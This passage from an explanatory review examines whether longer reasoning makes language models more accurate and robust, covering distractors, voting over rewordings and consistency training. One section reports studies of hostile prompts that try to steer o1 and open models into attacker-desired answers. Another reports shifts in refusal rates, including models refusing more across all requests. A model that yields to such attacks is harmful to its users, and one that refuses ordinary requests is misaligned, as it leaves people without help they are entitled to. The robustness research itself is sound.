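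Accuracy peaked at about 1,000 to 1,500 tokens on easy problems and about 7,500 to 8,000 on the hardest, so a single budget for all problems is too long for some and too short for others. The best length also depended on the task for the trained regression models that got worse with extra steps, although they got worse for a different reason, a badly learned update.

### Deliberately hostile prompts

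The benefits of more reasoning are generally small, but they are larger against hostile prompts. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) measured how often such prompts made OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini give the response an attacker wanted. This measure counts only answers that changed in the attacker's favor. With more reasoning, the attacks succeeded less often on most tasks, and in many cases hardly ever at the highest reasoning settings. The models had no special training against these attacks. The main exceptions were requests where the rules were ambiguous, because more reasoning doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

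Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in 12 open models when they judged only the final answer. When they judged the reasoning text instead, longer reasoning made the models less robust. This is nearly inevitable, because each additional sentence gives the model another chance to write something it should have left out. The loss of robustness matters if an attacker can read the reasoning, or if the model can act, for example by running a search, before it finishes reasoning.

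The gains also depend on how robust the model already is. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning did little for one model that reads images. After further training made its image-processing component more robust, the same extra reasoning helped considerably.

Thinking has less effect on ordinary decisions about whether to refuse a request. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that between 70% and 97% of prompts got the same decision with and without thinking. Where decisions changed, models mostly became more likely to answer or more likely to refuse across all requests. None consistently got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

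### Why reasoning can help and harm

Many chains begin by restating the problem. If Herman's prompt says "Feburary", the model will probably write "February" in its first line, and later steps can work from the corrected text. A restatement can also put facts that come in an unusual order into the usual one. But if the prompt mentions that Herman's neighbour owns three cats, a careful list of the facts will include the cats. The number 3 then appears in both the prompt and the reasoning, which gives every later step another chance to use it.

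The repair model from the section on errors in the middle of the chain, with its error rate e and recovery rate r, can describe both cases. If a chain starts out wrong with probability p₀, the chance that it is wrong after n steps is

pₙ = L + (p₀ − L)(1 − e − r)ⁿ, where L = e/(e + r)

With e = 1% and r = 9%, L is 10%. The table compares a prompt the model initially misreads 30% of the time with one it initially always reads correctly.

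| Steps | Often misread at first | Always read correctly at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0% |
| 10 | 17% | 6.5% |
| 30 | 10.8% | 9.6% |
| Limit | 10% | 10% |

The error rate approaches the same level from above in one case and from below in the other, just as the bound on the hidden-state shift can fall or rise depending on where it starts. Longer reasoning should therefore reduce errors when a quick answer is unreliable and add them when a quick answer is nearly always right. A distractor that stays tempting throughout the chain raises e and therefore the final error rate, which is 25% if e is 3% instead of 1%.

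Most of the evidence fits this description. Claude Opus 4 lost accuracy on a counting question that it could answer without thinking, accuracy on easy competition problems peaked early, and hostile prompts often succeeded against short reasoning but less often against long reasoning. The results on altered programming tasks fit less well. A pseudocode plan also restates the task, so it should have removed misspellings, but they did slightly more damage with a plan than without one. Perhaps models of that size copy the misreading into the plan.

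### Voting over several wordings

A model can also use extra computation to produce several shorter chains instead of a longer one. It answers several rewordings of the question, and the software keeps the most common answer. The figures below, from Faghih and colleagues, show the gain from this method, averaged over their 13 models.

| Benchmark | Original wording | Average wording | Vote over wordings |
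|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.4% | 82.2% | 86.1% |
| MATH-500 | 74.4% | 71.5% | 72.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8% | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SimpleQA | 7.9% | 7.2% | 7.0% |

On GSM8K, voting recovers about three quarters of the accuracy that the average wording loses relative to the original. One possible reason for the remaining gap is that the models were trained on these well-known questions. Another is that some rewordings changed the meaning. Human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of pairs had exactly the same meaning, and the rest could account for part of a 5-point loss.

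Voting helps only on questions that a model usually, but not always, answers correctly. If it answers a question correctly for 80% of its wordings, a majority of five independent answers is correct 94% of the time. If it answers correctly for only 30%, and its wrong answers agree with each other, the majority is correct 16% of the time. SimpleQA covers obscure facts that most of these models haven't learned, which explains why voting doesn't help there. Voting also changes nothing if a model gets 80% of questions right under every wording and the rest wrong under every wording.

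Voting over reworded versions of a prompt may not remove the effect of an irrelevant sentence, because careful rewordings keep that sentence. Voting over several chains for the same prompt can still help, since the sentence won't mislead every chain. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) notes that this kind of voting improved results in the original GSM-IC study.

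The gain of 3.9 points over the average wording on GSM8K took extra computation, because each vote requires several answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) argues that a single longer chain and a vote over several chains are different methods, and that comparisons should report the computation each one uses. In Zhou and colleagues' results, R1-32B scored 46.5% with a budget of 4,000 tokens and 55.8% with 12,000. Three chains of 4,000 tokens use about as much computation as one of 12,000, so voting would have to add more than 9 points to beat the single chain. With a total budget of 24,000 tokens, a vote that added even 3 points would probably win, because chains of 8,000 tokens already score 53.8% and a single chain stops improving by 12,000.

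This agrees with *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), which concludes that extra computation helps most when it produces varied attempts and there is a reliable way to choose among them. Longer reasoning does not by itself provide either of these.

### Training for steadier answers

Training can target consistency directly by rewarding a model for giving the same answer to several versions of a prompt. The reward must also depend on correctness, or a model could get it by answering "90 cups" to every prompt. The trained model doesn't need extra chains, so any improvement comes without more computation per answer.

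How much irrelevant text affects a model depends heavily on how the model was trained. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in several ways on questions with distractors, then tested it with misleading passages. The results are harmonic means over the 11 datasets.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.6 |
| A prompt designed to help the model cope with distractors | 25.0 |
| Imitating example solutions | 16.7 |
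| Reward for correct answers | 31.5 |
| Reward for correct answers and for finding the useful text | 33.4 |

Imitation made the model worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to forgetting earlier skills. Rewarding correct answers produced most of the gain, and an additional reward for picking out the useful text added a little more. They report that this additional reward helped much more with unrelated documents, with an average of 55.5 compared with 38.1 without it, but the individual scores behind the 55.5 have a harmonic mean of only 44.6.

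Yang and colleagues had more success with imitation, on their narrower set of generated word problems. Models trained on many distractors handled any number of them better, even on problems longer than those in training. On these longer problems, accuracy rose by up to a further 6.29% with a search that scored partial solutions and dropped the weaker ones. The search also uses extra computation, but uses it to compare alternatives at each step, so it can drop a chain that has started to use the neighbour's cats in favour of one that hasn't.
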